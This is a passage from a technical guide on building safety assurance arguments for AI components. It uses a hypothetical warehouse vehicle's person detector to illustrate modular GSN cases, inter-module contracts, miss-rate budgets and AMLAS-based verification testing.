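A team writing a separate argument for the AI aspects of a system can start from the list of objectives published by the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The current edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), concentrates on autonomy and on the AI and machine learning behind it. For general safety engineering, SASWG expects readers to follow existing standards and good practice. The club's web page, *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, still presents version 3.

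Version 3, which the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) released two years earlier, has the same scope and sorts its objectives into three levels. In the depot, they would correspond to the following:

- **Computation:** the detector itself, which turns a camera image into a report of people ahead. Work at this level mostly aims to prevent faults.
- **Autonomy architecture:** the checks around the detector, such as software that notices a dirty lens. Work at this level mostly aims to tolerate faults. One objective is that the system tolerates inputs unlike those in training.
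- **Platform:** the whole vehicle, and what it should and should not do. One objective is that somebody has defined acceptably safe behaviour for it.

Only the computation level corresponds closely to the detector. A depot that passed the whole list to the detector's supplier would be asking the supplier to define safe behaviour for a vehicle it did not design. The "AI aspects" of a system therefore cover more than the learned component, and dividing the work by this guidance differs from dividing it at the detector's boundary.

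SASWG's guidance is not tied to any particular structure of safety argument, so it can be used with all three forms. Users can rearrange the objectives to suit their system architecture or organisation, but the group expects evidence that the objectives have been met. In the 2022 edition, the group reported that several projects had applied the objectives, but it did not yet consider them "proven through use". The objectives had much stronger support from theory than from practice.

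### Reasons to keep the argument whole

The main objection to splitting the argument is that nobody can tell what a learned component must do by looking at the component alone. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its model learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended large changes between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians treating the same patients had made such changes in 3%.

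The developers then gave the model information about the relative change in dose and modified its training objective to penalize large changes. After retraining, the share fell to 8%. The improvement came from translating a clinical hazard into a training requirement. A team that worked only from a general measure of treatment success might not have looked for sudden changes. That team also could not decide whether 8% was acceptable, because that depends on what the hospital's staff and equipment would do with a recommendation for a sudden change.

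The surrounding design also determines how much the component argument has to prove. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose stabilisation relies on AI. A monitor can limit the AI's outputs so that no sudden command reaches the propellers, and the requirements on the model may then be less demanding. If engineers later remove the monitor, the argument for the model may become too weak even though the model has not changed.

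*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) finds that the aviation literature offers relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements. This is a problem for anyone splitting an argument, because the split relies on that allocation. If the allocation leaves out a hazard, the owners of both parts of the argument can meet all their requirements while the hazard remains.

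UK defence policy in JSP 936 leans the same way. It treats AI assurance as an overlay on traditional assurance (paragraph 205) and requires the wider safety cases to cover AI's safety risks (paragraph 191). It only advises against duplicate processes, but teams must pass any new hazard that AI introduces back to the system-level safety process (paragraph 142). The Ministry of Defence also wants teams to consider AI assurance in the context of the system, because some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable (paragraph 207).

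Linked modules are still compatible with this, since a module for the detector can sit inside the wider safety case. Separate cases are harder to reconcile with it, because a project would have to explain why it needed a second approval process and how hazards found in one case would be carried over to the other.

Barker and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, also keep the AI evidence within the overall safety case. They start from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. Engineers still analyse hazards and allocate safety targets as the standard describes, and they add AI-specific methods only when they build and test the system. The learned component gets its own kind of evidence, but its safety target comes from the same analysis as the targets for conventional components such as brakes.

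### The BIG argument: modules under a whole-system claim

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument, which covers the whole system but is divided into linked GSN modules on three levels. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy), integrated (connecting social and technical claims) and grounded (building on established safety practice).

The ethics argument is at the top. Its central claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. One supporting claim is that no group bears risk without getting some benefit. In the depot, visiting contractors might be such a group, because they have to walk past the vehicles but receive none of the supplies. The depot would have to find some benefit for them or keep their walkways away from the vehicles' routes.

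One or more system safety arguments support the ethics argument. Each is meant to show that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both within and outside its defined operating context. Authors list the hazardous scenarios, derive safety requirements from them and show that the system meets those requirements. They also give a separate argument for believing that the list of scenarios is complete. The pattern for this level is SACE, which the University of York now publishes as version 1.1. Its guidance also refers readers to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives.

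Arguments about AI models are at the bottom. A model trained for one purpose, such as the depot's detector, gets an argument based on AMLAS. The top claim is that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. A general-purpose model gets an argument about dangerous capabilities and the controls on them. An optional link connects the two arguments when developers build a specialised model on a general-purpose one.

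Each level takes its requirements from the level above. If the detector misses wheelchair users too often, a reader can trace the problem from the test results up to the hazard, and from there to the claim about who bears the risk. The BIG argument therefore answers the objection that splitting obscures the whole, as long as someone keeps the links accurate. Habli and colleagues concentrate on structure and do not assign an owner to each module, so the same diagram could describe a single argument divided into sections or a case in which every module has a different owner.

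There is little evidence for preferring one form over another. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible rather than because research has conclusively shown that they work, and they call for case studies on real AI systems. A useful study would give reviewers a split and an unsplit case for the same system, with the same errors planted in both, and count how many they found in each. Habli, Jöckel, Barker and their respective colleagues illustrate their methods with examples but do not make this comparison. The choice therefore rests on engineering judgement, as does the following procedure.

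### A decision procedure

The questions are in order, because a "no" to either of the first two rules out a split for the time being.

1. **Can anyone give the component a requirement that they can check?** The requirement must concern something the component does by itself, under stated conditions, with a limit that a feasible test could show it had exceeded. If there is no such requirement, keep a single argument for the whole system, or change the design so that a conventional part limits what the component can do.
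2. **Will one person own the system argument and have the authority to reject any part of it?** If not, appoint that person before splitting anything.
3. **Must another body approve a self-contained case for the component, or is an outside assessor the only person the supplier will allow to see the evidence?** If either is true, write separate cases.
4. **Can one owner understand all the evidence, keep up with its changes and answer for claims other than safety?** If so, write a single argument. If not, use linked modules.

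The first question is whether the component has a checkable requirement, because without one a component argument has nothing definite to prove. It is easy to say yes too quickly, since some system requirements depend on more than the component. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. The alert service must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. Engineers can assign most of that requirement to the network and test it on images of known fires. The service must also inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. Testing the network alone could not show that this requirement is met, because the timing also depends on when the satellite passes overhead and how quickly the ground station forwards the alert. Engineers would first have to work out how much of the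 three hours to allot to the network.

The answer can still be "yes" without a detailed specification. When a team cannot break a requirement down into detailed software requirements, the Ministry of Defence requires it to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement (paragraph 144). Barker and colleagues draw on a similar distinction in IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Engineers can develop and review Class 1 technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class 2 technology, which typically includes learned perception modules such as the depot's detector, needs additional methods. JSP 936 forbids the use of AI in applications where the uncertainty is too great for any available method (paragraph 206).

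For the depot's detector, the requirement comes from the blind corners, where someone may step out too close for the scanner and brakes to prevent a collision. Suppose this happens 20 times a year to a person whom the camera could have seen beforehand. The duty holder will tolerate a vehicle arriving at full speed on such an occasion at most once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The detector may therefore miss at most

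$$\frac{0.1}{20} = 0.005$$

of these people, or one in 200. If the detector misses nobody in about 600 independent test encounters, the depot can claim with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Staging 600 encounters is tedious but feasible.

The limit is this modest only because the scanner protects people everywhere else. Without the scanner, the detector might face 20,000 people a year in the vehicle's path. The same tolerance would then allow one miss in 200,000, and the depot would need about 600,000 encounters without a miss. In that case, the answer to the opening question would probably be "no".

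The calculation also depends on which people the camera is tested on. Someone crouching behind a trolley at a corner is both harder for the camera to see and more likely to appear suddenly. A miss rate measured on people walking down an open aisle is a poor guide to how often the camera would miss that person, so the requirement has to specify people near blind corners.

The safety duty holder will own the system argument and can refuse the detector. The AI officer must approve the detector but does not need a self-contained case to do so, and the purchase contract allows the duty holder's own reviewer to inspect the supplier's test images. These facts rule out separate cases. However, the vehicle maker's safety engineer cannot judge the training data, the supplier retrains the detector four times a year, and the AI officer wants an argument about staff privacy. The depot therefore chooses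 linked modules rather than one argument.

The supplier's lead data scientist owns the detector module, and the safety engineer owns the module covering the scanner, brakes, driving software and procedures. The AI officer approves the detector module and owns a short module on the lawful use of images. The duty holder owns the system argument and alone accepts the remaining risk. If the supplier later sells the detector to other manufacturers as a certified safety component, another body may have to assess it separately, and the depot would have to answer the third question again.

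The depot's language model has no module of its own in the assurance argument, because nobody can list everything that staff might type or say how often a misunderstood request would send a vehicle somewhere dangerous. The depot relies instead on software that blocks vehicles from untested routes. Engineers can state the blocking requirement exactly and test it route by route, so it belongs in the safety engineer's module.

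## Recording what each argument needs from the other

The depot's duty holder has to sign a system argument that rests largely on the lead data scientist's detector module and the safety engineer's vehicle module, which covers the conventional part. The duty holder does not have to follow every test in these modules, but does need to know exactly what each one guarantees and under what conditions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns in its guidance that when several teams build one case, they may leave the relationships between their arguments implicit. Reviewers then struggle to spot gaps, duplication and mismatches.

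### Modules and away goals

In some aircraft, many functions share a set of computers, and engineers can move a function from one computer to another. A traditional safety case covers one fixed arrangement, so every move could require a new case. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposed dividing the case into modules that engineers can replace one at a time, as they do with the software.

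This works only if each module has a defined interface. Kelly's interface has seven items, which might be filled in as follows for the depot's detector module.

| Interface item | Detector module |
|---|---|
| Goals the module supports | The detector reports people in the vehicle's path and misses no more than an agreed share of them |
| Evidence it presents | Test results and a record of the test images |
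| Context it defines | The lighting, speeds and camera height in the tests |
| Goals that still need support from elsewhere | The camera lens stays clean |
| Goals it takes from a named module | The mount keeps the camera aligned (vehicle module) |
| Evidence it takes from a named module | The vibration test report for the mount (vehicle module) |
| Context it takes from a named module | The list of approved routes (system argument) |

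Kelly compares this to a long-established way of specifying software, in which a program guarantees a result if certain conditions hold. The goals in the top row are the guarantee, and the last four rows are the conditions. The evidence and context in the rows between must not conflict with those of any other module.

Kelly wants the interface to list all of a module's context and evidence, including items from deep inside the argument. Engineers who reuse a component without knowing its assumptions may put it somewhere those assumptions are false. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the consequences.

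GSN has a symbol called an away goal for a claim that one module uses and another supports. It looks like an ordinary goal with the supporting module's name at the bottom. In the depot's system argument, the goal "the vehicle stops for people on open routes" has two away goals beneath it. One points to the detector module's claim about missed people, and the other points to the vehicle module's claim about the scanner.

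Away goals also make loops easier to find. Kelly points out that two modules can support each other without circular reasoning if the references concern separate lines of argument. For example, the detector module can rely on the vehicle module for a steady camera mount while the vehicle module relies on the detector module for prompt reports. But if the detector's argument and the scanner's argument each rely on the other to cover its weaknesses, a reader who follows the away goals returns to the starting claim.

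The *GSN Community Standard* version 3 (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), which software maker Adelard lists as the latest version on its page *Goal structuring notation*, also has away versions of evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. Under the standard, an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so authors need not repeat it. This is convenient when one person writes the whole argument, but if the argument continues in another company's module, the people there may never have seen the assumption, and somebody has to compare it with their module.

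### Checking that two modules fit

Kelly describes three steps for joining a pair of modules. Engineers first match the goals one module needs with the goals the other supports. They then check that the context and evidence on both sides are consistent. Finally, they confirm that every item one module takes from the other exists there.

Matching the goals can be harder than it looks. Suppose the supplier reports that the detector overlooks a person in 1 image out of 20, while the system argument needs the rate at which it misses a person altogether. The second rate can't be calculated from the first alone, because a person who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. If the camera takes twelve images of each person, treating the errors as unrelated would give a chance of about 1 in 4 quadrillion of missing someone in all twelve, which is not credible. Kelly recommends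 a separate module to bridge claims that do not match directly, with an argument for why one supports the other. Here it would be simpler to ask the supplier to report how often the detector misses a person in all twelve images.

Kelly calls the consistency check "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". Evidence in one module may depend on two parts of a system being independent, while a design description in the other shows that they are connected. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that assumptions need not be identical, as long as combining the modules does not narrow the scope of the overall claim. For example, the modules are compatible if the supplier tested the detector at up to 3 metres per second and the vehicles never exceed 2, but not if the supplier tested it only up to 2 and the vehicles can reach 3.

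When the modules fit together, engineers record the result in a safety case contract. Kelly's version of the contract is a table listing the participating modules, the goals matched between them, the context and evidence agreed to be consistent, and the cross-references checked. The owner of a module can then change its contents without affecting the other modules, as long as the guarantee still holds.

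In the current version of GSN, the contract is a small module with its own argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives an example in which goals from two modules together support a goal in a third. The contract includes the claim that all three modules have consistent contexts, and refers to a separate module that contains the argument for this claim. This is an improvement on Kelly's table, where consistency is an entry that a reviewer must take on trust.

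Writing an interface rigorously takes a lot of work, and the working group sees little value in doing so between parts that need only modest assurance and seldom change. The detector changes four times a year and people's safety depends on it, so the effort is worthwhile. A contract like the depot's needs no special software beyond a text editor. In 2021 the working group found that very few tools fully supported modules, although Adelard now claims that its own tool fully supports version 3.

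### Supplier, manufacturer and operator

The same approach can connect companies. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, report on ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They propose an assurance case for each of three organisations:

- **The supplier** argues that its component has certain safety properties.
- **The manufacturer** argues that the machine is acceptably safe for its intended use.
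- **The operator** argues that the machine is acceptably safe in the place and manner in which it is actually used.

Each case has guarantees and demands, and the manufacturer checks that they match. Adler and Klaes give the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier might guarantee that the report is always correct if the incoming data are free of certain errors. That condition is a demand that the case for the component supplying the data has to meet.

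No component can meet some demands. For example, if the device finds workers with an infrared camera, their body heat has to be detectable through their clothes. The manufacturer can only pass this demand on as a restriction on use, and the operator has to enforce it with a rule about what people wear. Adler and Klaes explain that in machinery safety, such instructions are the last resort, after safer design and protective devices. A manufacturer who reads the demand early enough might choose a different camera.

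In the depot, the safety engineer works for the manufacturer and the duty holder works for the operator. Only the duty holder has authority over what people wear there, so the supplier has to give any demand about clothing to the safety engineer, who passes it on to the duty holder.

Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, but did not report a trial on a product. One problem raised there was that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. Matching guarantees with demands does not solve this, because an auditor still has to judge whether the argument behind each guarantee is good enough.

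### How often the detector may miss someone

The contract must include a figure for missed people. The limit of 1 in 200 from the decision procedure applies near blind corners, where the scanner cannot prevent a collision. On open routes the scanner gives the vehicle a second chance to detect someone, so the depot needs a separate calculation. The numbers are again invented.

On open routes, the duty holder will tolerate at most 1 failure to stop for a person per million hours of driving. A vehicle encounters someone in its path 0.1 times an hour, and the scanner misses 1 person in 1,000. If *p* is the share of people the detector misses, and the two devices fail independently, then

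$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times p \le \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{1}{100}$$

In a million hours, the vehicles encounter 100,000 people. The scanner misses 100 of them, and the detector may miss at most one of those 100.

The limit therefore has to hold for the people the scanner misses, who may not be typical. The independence assumption is that the detector does as well with them as with everyone else, and the integration argument will have to address whether this is true. The calculation gives no credit for the remote supervisor, because nobody has shown that a person watching a screen would react in time. Brake failures would make both devices useless, so they have a separate limit in the vehicle module.

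Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that learned models for common classification tasks generally get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, even after many measures to prevent errors. Detecting people in a series of images is a different task, but the comparison suggests that a limit of 1 in 100 is demanding but not unrealistic. The detector's argument also depends heavily on the scanner. If the scanner missed 1 person in 100, the detector could miss only 1 in 1,000, which is the best rate in that range.

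The depot also has to divide the time allowed before braking starts. Suppose the vehicle must start to brake within half a second of a person coming into view. The safety engineer could allow 0.3 seconds for the detector and 0.2 for the driving software, and each owner could test their own part. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that budgets like this tend to give pessimistic results. Testing the whole sequence may show that there is time to spare, but neither owner could sign for that result alone.

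### The depot's contract

A safety case contract is separate from the purchase contract. It records what the arguments depend on but may not be legally binding, so anything the depot might have to enforce against the supplier should also be in the purchase contract.

The depot's contract includes a performance figure and the confidence in it, access to evidence, named owners, and events that end the agreement, none of which has a specific place in Kelly's format. The owner of a claim has to support it, and the owner of an assumption has to keep it true or tell the duty holder when it no longer is. The real document would give each person's name beside their post.

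| Item | Agreed entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed behaviour | The detector reports a person in the vehicle's path within 0.3 seconds of the person coming into view | Lead data scientist |
| Performance figure and confidence | The detector misses at most 1 person in 100 on open routes and 1 in 200 near blind corners, with 95% confidence in each figure. Both hold separately in ordinary daylight, low sun and lamplight | Lead data scientist |
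| Operating conditions | Approved routes with dry, level floors; speeds up to 2 metres per second; daylight or working lamps | Safety engineer |
| Assumption about the camera | The lens is clean and the camera points straight ahead. Staff check both before each shift | Safety engineer |
| Assumption about the scanner | The scanner misses at most 1 person in 1,000 on open routes | Safety engineer |
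| Assumptions about people | People wear the kinds of clothing that appear in the test images. On open routes, a vehicle encounters someone in its path at most 0.1 times an hour | Duty holder |
| Independence assumption | On open routes, the detector misses at most 1 in 100 of the people whom the scanner misses | Safety engineer |
| Access to evidence | The duty holder's reviewer can inspect the test images, the results and the list of known errors | Lead data scientist |
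| Events that void the contract | A retrained detector enters use before passing the agreed tests; the camera or its position changes; vehicles start using a new route; the supplier ends access to the evidence; an owner reports that an assumption is false | Duty holder |

If one of the events in the last row occurs, the vehicles stay parked until the owners have reviewed and re-signed the contract.

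The independence assumption concerns both devices rather than either one alone, so it could easily have been left without an owner. The safety engineer owns it and has to find evidence for it, because the safety engineer knows where both devices sit on the vehicle and can arrange to test them together. The data scientist knows little about the scanner, and the duty holder has authority over everything but may lack the technical knowledge. The duty holder still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

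Suppliers to UK defence already have to provide some of this information. The Ministry of Defence requires every model for real-world use to come with information for judging its risks (paragraph 165). The software requirements must also describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed (paragraph 145). Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes templates that the Defence AI Centre has since published for recording such details. A model card covers a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card covers the system around it. A supplier's model card could fill several rows of the depot's contract, but someone at the depot would still have to agree to check the lens.

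The contract also has to specify which module versions it covers. If every module cites the version numbers of all the others, changing one means reissuing them all. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests keeping the version numbers in a single index, so that a change affects only one module and the index.

### Sending new hazards back to the vehicle's safety engineer

So far, requirements have passed from the system argument down to the detector. Hazards sometimes have to pass from the detector back up to the system argument. In UK defence, teams must look for hazards that the use of AI introduces, including those from faulty data (paragraph 141), before passing new ones back to the system level. The system-level safety process then deals with them through derived requirements (paragraph 142). These arise from a design choice, such as using a learned detector, rather than from the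 system's original purpose.

Suppose the data scientist discovers that the detector sometimes mistakes a life-size safety poster for a person. In the depot, the return path would have four steps:

1. The data scientist measures how often this happens and tells the safety engineer.
2. The safety engineer works out the consequences for the vehicle. It brakes hard in an empty aisle, where a forklift driver following behind has no reason to expect it.
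3. The safety engineer writes derived requirements. The vehicle needs a brake light, forklift drivers must keep a set distance, and the detector may raise at most one false alarm in 200 hours.
4. The duty holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the owners add the limit on false alarms to the contract.

The data scientist could not have completed the second step alone, because it depends on the traffic in the depot. The new limit also rules out a detector that reports a person in every image. Such a detector would be useless, but it would satisfy a contract that limited only missed people, because it would never miss anybody.

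Faulty data can create hazards too. If hardly any of the training images show people carrying tall boxes, the detector may miss these people. The supplier can collect more images and retrain the detector, but until then the duty holder may have to keep people with tall boxes out of the vehicle aisles. That rule is a new assumption about people, so the contract should record it and name the duty holder as its owner.

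### When a supplier withholds evidence

The depot's reviewer can inspect the supplier's test images. But the reviewer cannot inspect the images used to train the original network if the supplier built the detector from another company's trained network and that company refuses to disclose them.

The Ministry of Defence addresses such gaps with extra assurance work by its own teams and a convincing argument from the supplier (paragraphs 198 and 201). For safety-related uses, the supplier must also show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and provide evidence to support the safety argument (paragraph 200). The team's qualifications, though reassuring, do not show how often the detector misses people.

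The duty holder should first identify which entry in the contract lacks support, because a gap may matter less than it seems. The depot can measure the miss rate with its own new images, without seeing the training images. But by testing, it will find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to look for. Someone could have tampered with the training images so that the detector ignores anyone wearing a certain badge, and the depot would be unlikely to test for that. This is one reason the Ministry of Defence requires documented origins for all training and test data (paragraph 202).

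Withholding evidence also makes it harder to find mistakes in the argument. Version 3 of GSN lets a module's owner publish different interfaces to different parties, partly to protect intellectual property. Adler and Klaes caution that hiding a module's contents has limits, because organisations know different things and so notice different problems. If the supplier doesn't know that depot staff carry tall boxes, and the staff don't know that the training images show hardly any, they can discover the problem only by comparing what they know.

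If the gap remains, the duty holder can rely less on the detector. Suppose the available evidence supports a miss rate of only 1 in 20. The expected number of failures to stop is then

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

per hour, which is five times the target. The depot could compensate with fences that reduce encounters from 0.1 to 0.02 an hour, or with a scanner that misses only 1 person in 5,000. Neither would help near blind corners, where the detector may miss only 1 person in 200. There the vehicles would have to slow down without waiting for the detector. If none of this is practical, the duty holder should reject the detector, as defence teams must when the uncertainty is too great (paragraph 206).

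### Faults to look for before signing

Assumptions without owners are easy to overlook because an entry can seem complete without naming anyone. If the contract says that "the operator" keeps the lens clean, the vehicle maker may take that to mean the depot's cleaners, while the depot expects the maintenance contractor to do it. A reviewer can phone the person named beside each assumption, ask when they last checked it, and treat the assumption as having no real owner if the question surprises them.

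Mismatched operating conditions often come from details that seem too obvious to write down. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group mentions units of measurement and reference points. Suppose the detector measures distance from the camera, which sits 0.6 metres behind the front bumper, while the safety engineer measures the braking zone from the bumper. A person the detector reports as 5 metres away is then only 4.4 metres from the bumper. Differences between the test site and the depot can cause similar problems. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and mitigate such differences when they demonstrate performance outside the final system (paragraph 175).

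Averages can hide dangerous conditions. Suppose 5% of encounters on open routes happen in low sun, when the detector misses 1 person in 10, and that it misses 1 in 200 the rest of the time. Its average miss rate is

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{10} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{200} = 0.00975$$

which is just within the limit of 1 in 100. But in low sun the vehicles fail to stop ten times as often as the target allows, even if the scanner is unaffected by the light. If low sun accounts for 20% of encounters in winter, the average rises to 0.024, or about 1 in 42, although the detector itself has not changed.

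This is why the depot's contract sets the limit separately for ordinary daylight, low sun and lamplight. Each condition then needs enough test encounters of its own, which roughly triples the testing. The depot cannot do this for every combination of light, clothing and speed, so the data scientist and the safety engineer have to choose the conditions in which they have reason to expect trouble and put those in the contract.

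## Building the argument for the learned component

The contract commits the supplier's lead data scientist to a detector that misses at most 1 person in 100 on open routes, a limit that follows from the risk target for the whole vehicle. The detector module has to show that the detector meets this limit. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with many small examples, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives its current form.

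The method has six stages, which run alongside the model's development. Each stage ends with a GSN argument pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks for the details of a particular component. The York researchers designed the method mainly for models that, like the depot's detector, learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed.

| Stage | Claim about the detector | Main support | Typical weakness |
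|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | It meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the depot | Descriptions of the vehicle, the depot and the detector's role | The description leaves out fog |
| Requirements | The measurable targets for the model capture what the vehicle needs | Expert review or simulation | An average hides people whom the detector never sees |
| Data | The images are good enough to train and test the model | Records of how the supplier collected and checked them | Some combinations of conditions are missing |
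| Learning | The supplier chose and trained the model in a suitable way | Development log and internal tests | The model has fitted its training images too closely |
| Verification | It meets each target on images that are new to it | Independent tests, sometimes mathematical proofs | The developers have already seen the test images |
| Deployment | It still meets its requirements on the vehicle | Tests on the vehicle's own computer, and monitoring | The installed version differs from the tested one |

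### The requirements that AMLAS takes as correct

AMLAS begins with the safety requirements that engineers have already allocated to the component and takes them as correct. The scoping pattern states this assumption explicitly. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the argument and evidence for it belong in the safety case for the overall system.

The lead data scientist therefore copies the limit of 1 in 100 into the detector module without defending it, and the duty holder has to defend it in the system argument. If the scanner missed 1 person in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the lead data scientist could still prove every claim in the detector module, but the vehicles would fail to stop ten times as often as the duty holder allows.

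Scoping gives the requirement a definite meaning by describing where and how the detector will work. Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine learning developers to discuss this description together, so that neither side relies on an assumption that would invalidate the case. In the depot, such a discussion would expose a gap in the contract, which specifies dry floors and either daylight or working lamps but omits the fog that drifts between the buildings on autumn mornings. The owners could keep the vehicles parked when it is foggy. Instead, they add fog to the contract as a fourth condition, alongside ordinary daylight, low sun and lamplight, and the detector has to meet its limits in fog too.

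### Turning a safety requirement into a target for the model

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of an object detector that must recognise stop signs for a self-driving car. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many images the camera takes of each one, and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per image and errors in position to 1.2 metres.

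The developers translate these three requirements into a measure that suits machine learning. They choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. They require a score of at least 0.90. A single score makes models easy to compare, but a model could offset extra missed signs by raising fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect developers to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees all three requirements. They also list the choice of precise metrics for safety as an open question.

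The 95% figure is also a rate per image, so it does not measure how often the detector misses a sign altogether. The depot's contract avoids this problem by counting encounters. An encounter is one person coming into a vehicle's path once, and it counts as a miss if the detector has not reported the person within 0.3 seconds, however many images the camera took.

The model also needs robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions in which it must reach its target. For stop signs, these conditions cover rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and how much of the sign is hidden. For people, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the model should recognise them in any pose. For the depot, the requirements would also cover tall boxes and trolleys that hide part of a person.

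Experts can review the resulting targets, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector only just meets them and check whether the vehicle remains safe. Simulation is particularly useful for finding a target that looks strict but permits dangerous mistakes.

### Images and labels

Because nobody can write a detailed specification for recognising people, the images have to supply much of it. Under AMLAS, they must therefore be relevant to the depot and its cameras, complete across the agreed conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced, with enough examples of each kind. The supplier divides the images into development images for training, internal test images for comparing models, and verification images for the final test.

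Completeness is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies with each added condition. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A supplier can at least list the combinations for which it has no images and explain why those gaps are tolerable. In the depot, the list might include someone crouching beside a tall box in lamplight.

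Labels depend on judgement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication rather than majority vote. The depot's labellers need a rule for a person hidden behind a rack except for a shoulder. Without one, some labellers will mark such people and others will leave them out, and the detector may learn to ignore them.

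Paterson and colleagues leave open how to justify these data requirements on safety grounds. Nobody can yet calculate how many images of crouching people would bring the miss rate below 1 in 100. The supplier can use the data argument to show that it collected sensible images, but can establish that there were enough only by testing the trained model.

### From training to the vehicle

The supplier trains many candidate models and uses a development log to explain its choice of network and settings and to record where the starting weights came from. A model may overfit, meaning it performs well on its training images but poorly on others. Internal tests help detect overfitting and help the data scientist choose between a model that misses fewer people and one that raises fewer false alarms. The contract limits both missed people and false alarms, so a candidate that exceeds either limit is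 rejected.

Once the developers consider a model ready for release, somebody else verifies it with images the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues explain that this separation is necessary because developers who know that the detector fails on a particular image can train a model to get that image right without fixing the general weakness behind the failure. How separate the testers must be depends on how critical the model is, and they may have to belong to another organisation.

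Formal verification can sometimes supplement these tests with mathematical proof, for example that small changes to an image never change the network's answer. Current techniques cannot handle many of the large networks that industry uses, and their results can be hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network tolerates changes of less than 0.06 in the pixel values of one image does little to show how it copes with rain.

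Deployment can undo some of this work. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's small computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely. Engineers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer to check whether the detector still meets its requirements. The depot has another reason to repeat its tests on the computer it will use, because a test on the supplier's faster machines would not show whether the detector reports people within 0.3 seconds.

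Applying AMLAS can also reveal hazards that nobody predicted. When researchers applied it to a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, they found that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. They had to go back to the hazard analysis because the original requirements omitted this hazard, so testing against them could not have dealt with it.

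### How many encounters to test

The verification stage requires enough test encounters to support the promised miss rate. If a detector misses a share *p* of people, the chance that it misses nobody in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The depot wants a detector that misses 1 person in 100 to have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

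The smallest whole number is 299. A worse detector is even less likely to pass, so 299 encounters without a miss support the claim with 95% confidence. This means that the test would reject a detector at the limit at least 95 times in 100, not that this particular detector has a 95% probability of being good enough.

If the depot allows one miss, a detector at the limit can pass by missing nobody or by missing exactly one person. The combined chance falls to 5% only at 473 encounters:

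$$0.99^{473} + 473 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{472} \approx 0.0498$$

A good detector is more likely to pass the longer test. One that misses only 1 person in 1,000 would pass the 299-encounter test 74% of the time and the 473-encounter test 92% of the time.

The depot has to choose between the two tests in advance. Otherwise the tester might see one miss in 299 encounters and continue to 473, hoping for no more. With that second chance, a detector at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Trying several models on the same test is worse. If the supplier tested 20 models, all exactly at the limit and with unrelated errors, at least one would have a 64% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. This is another reason to use the internal test images to choose the model and keep the verification images for a single final test.

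#### Why 299 video frames are not 299 encounters

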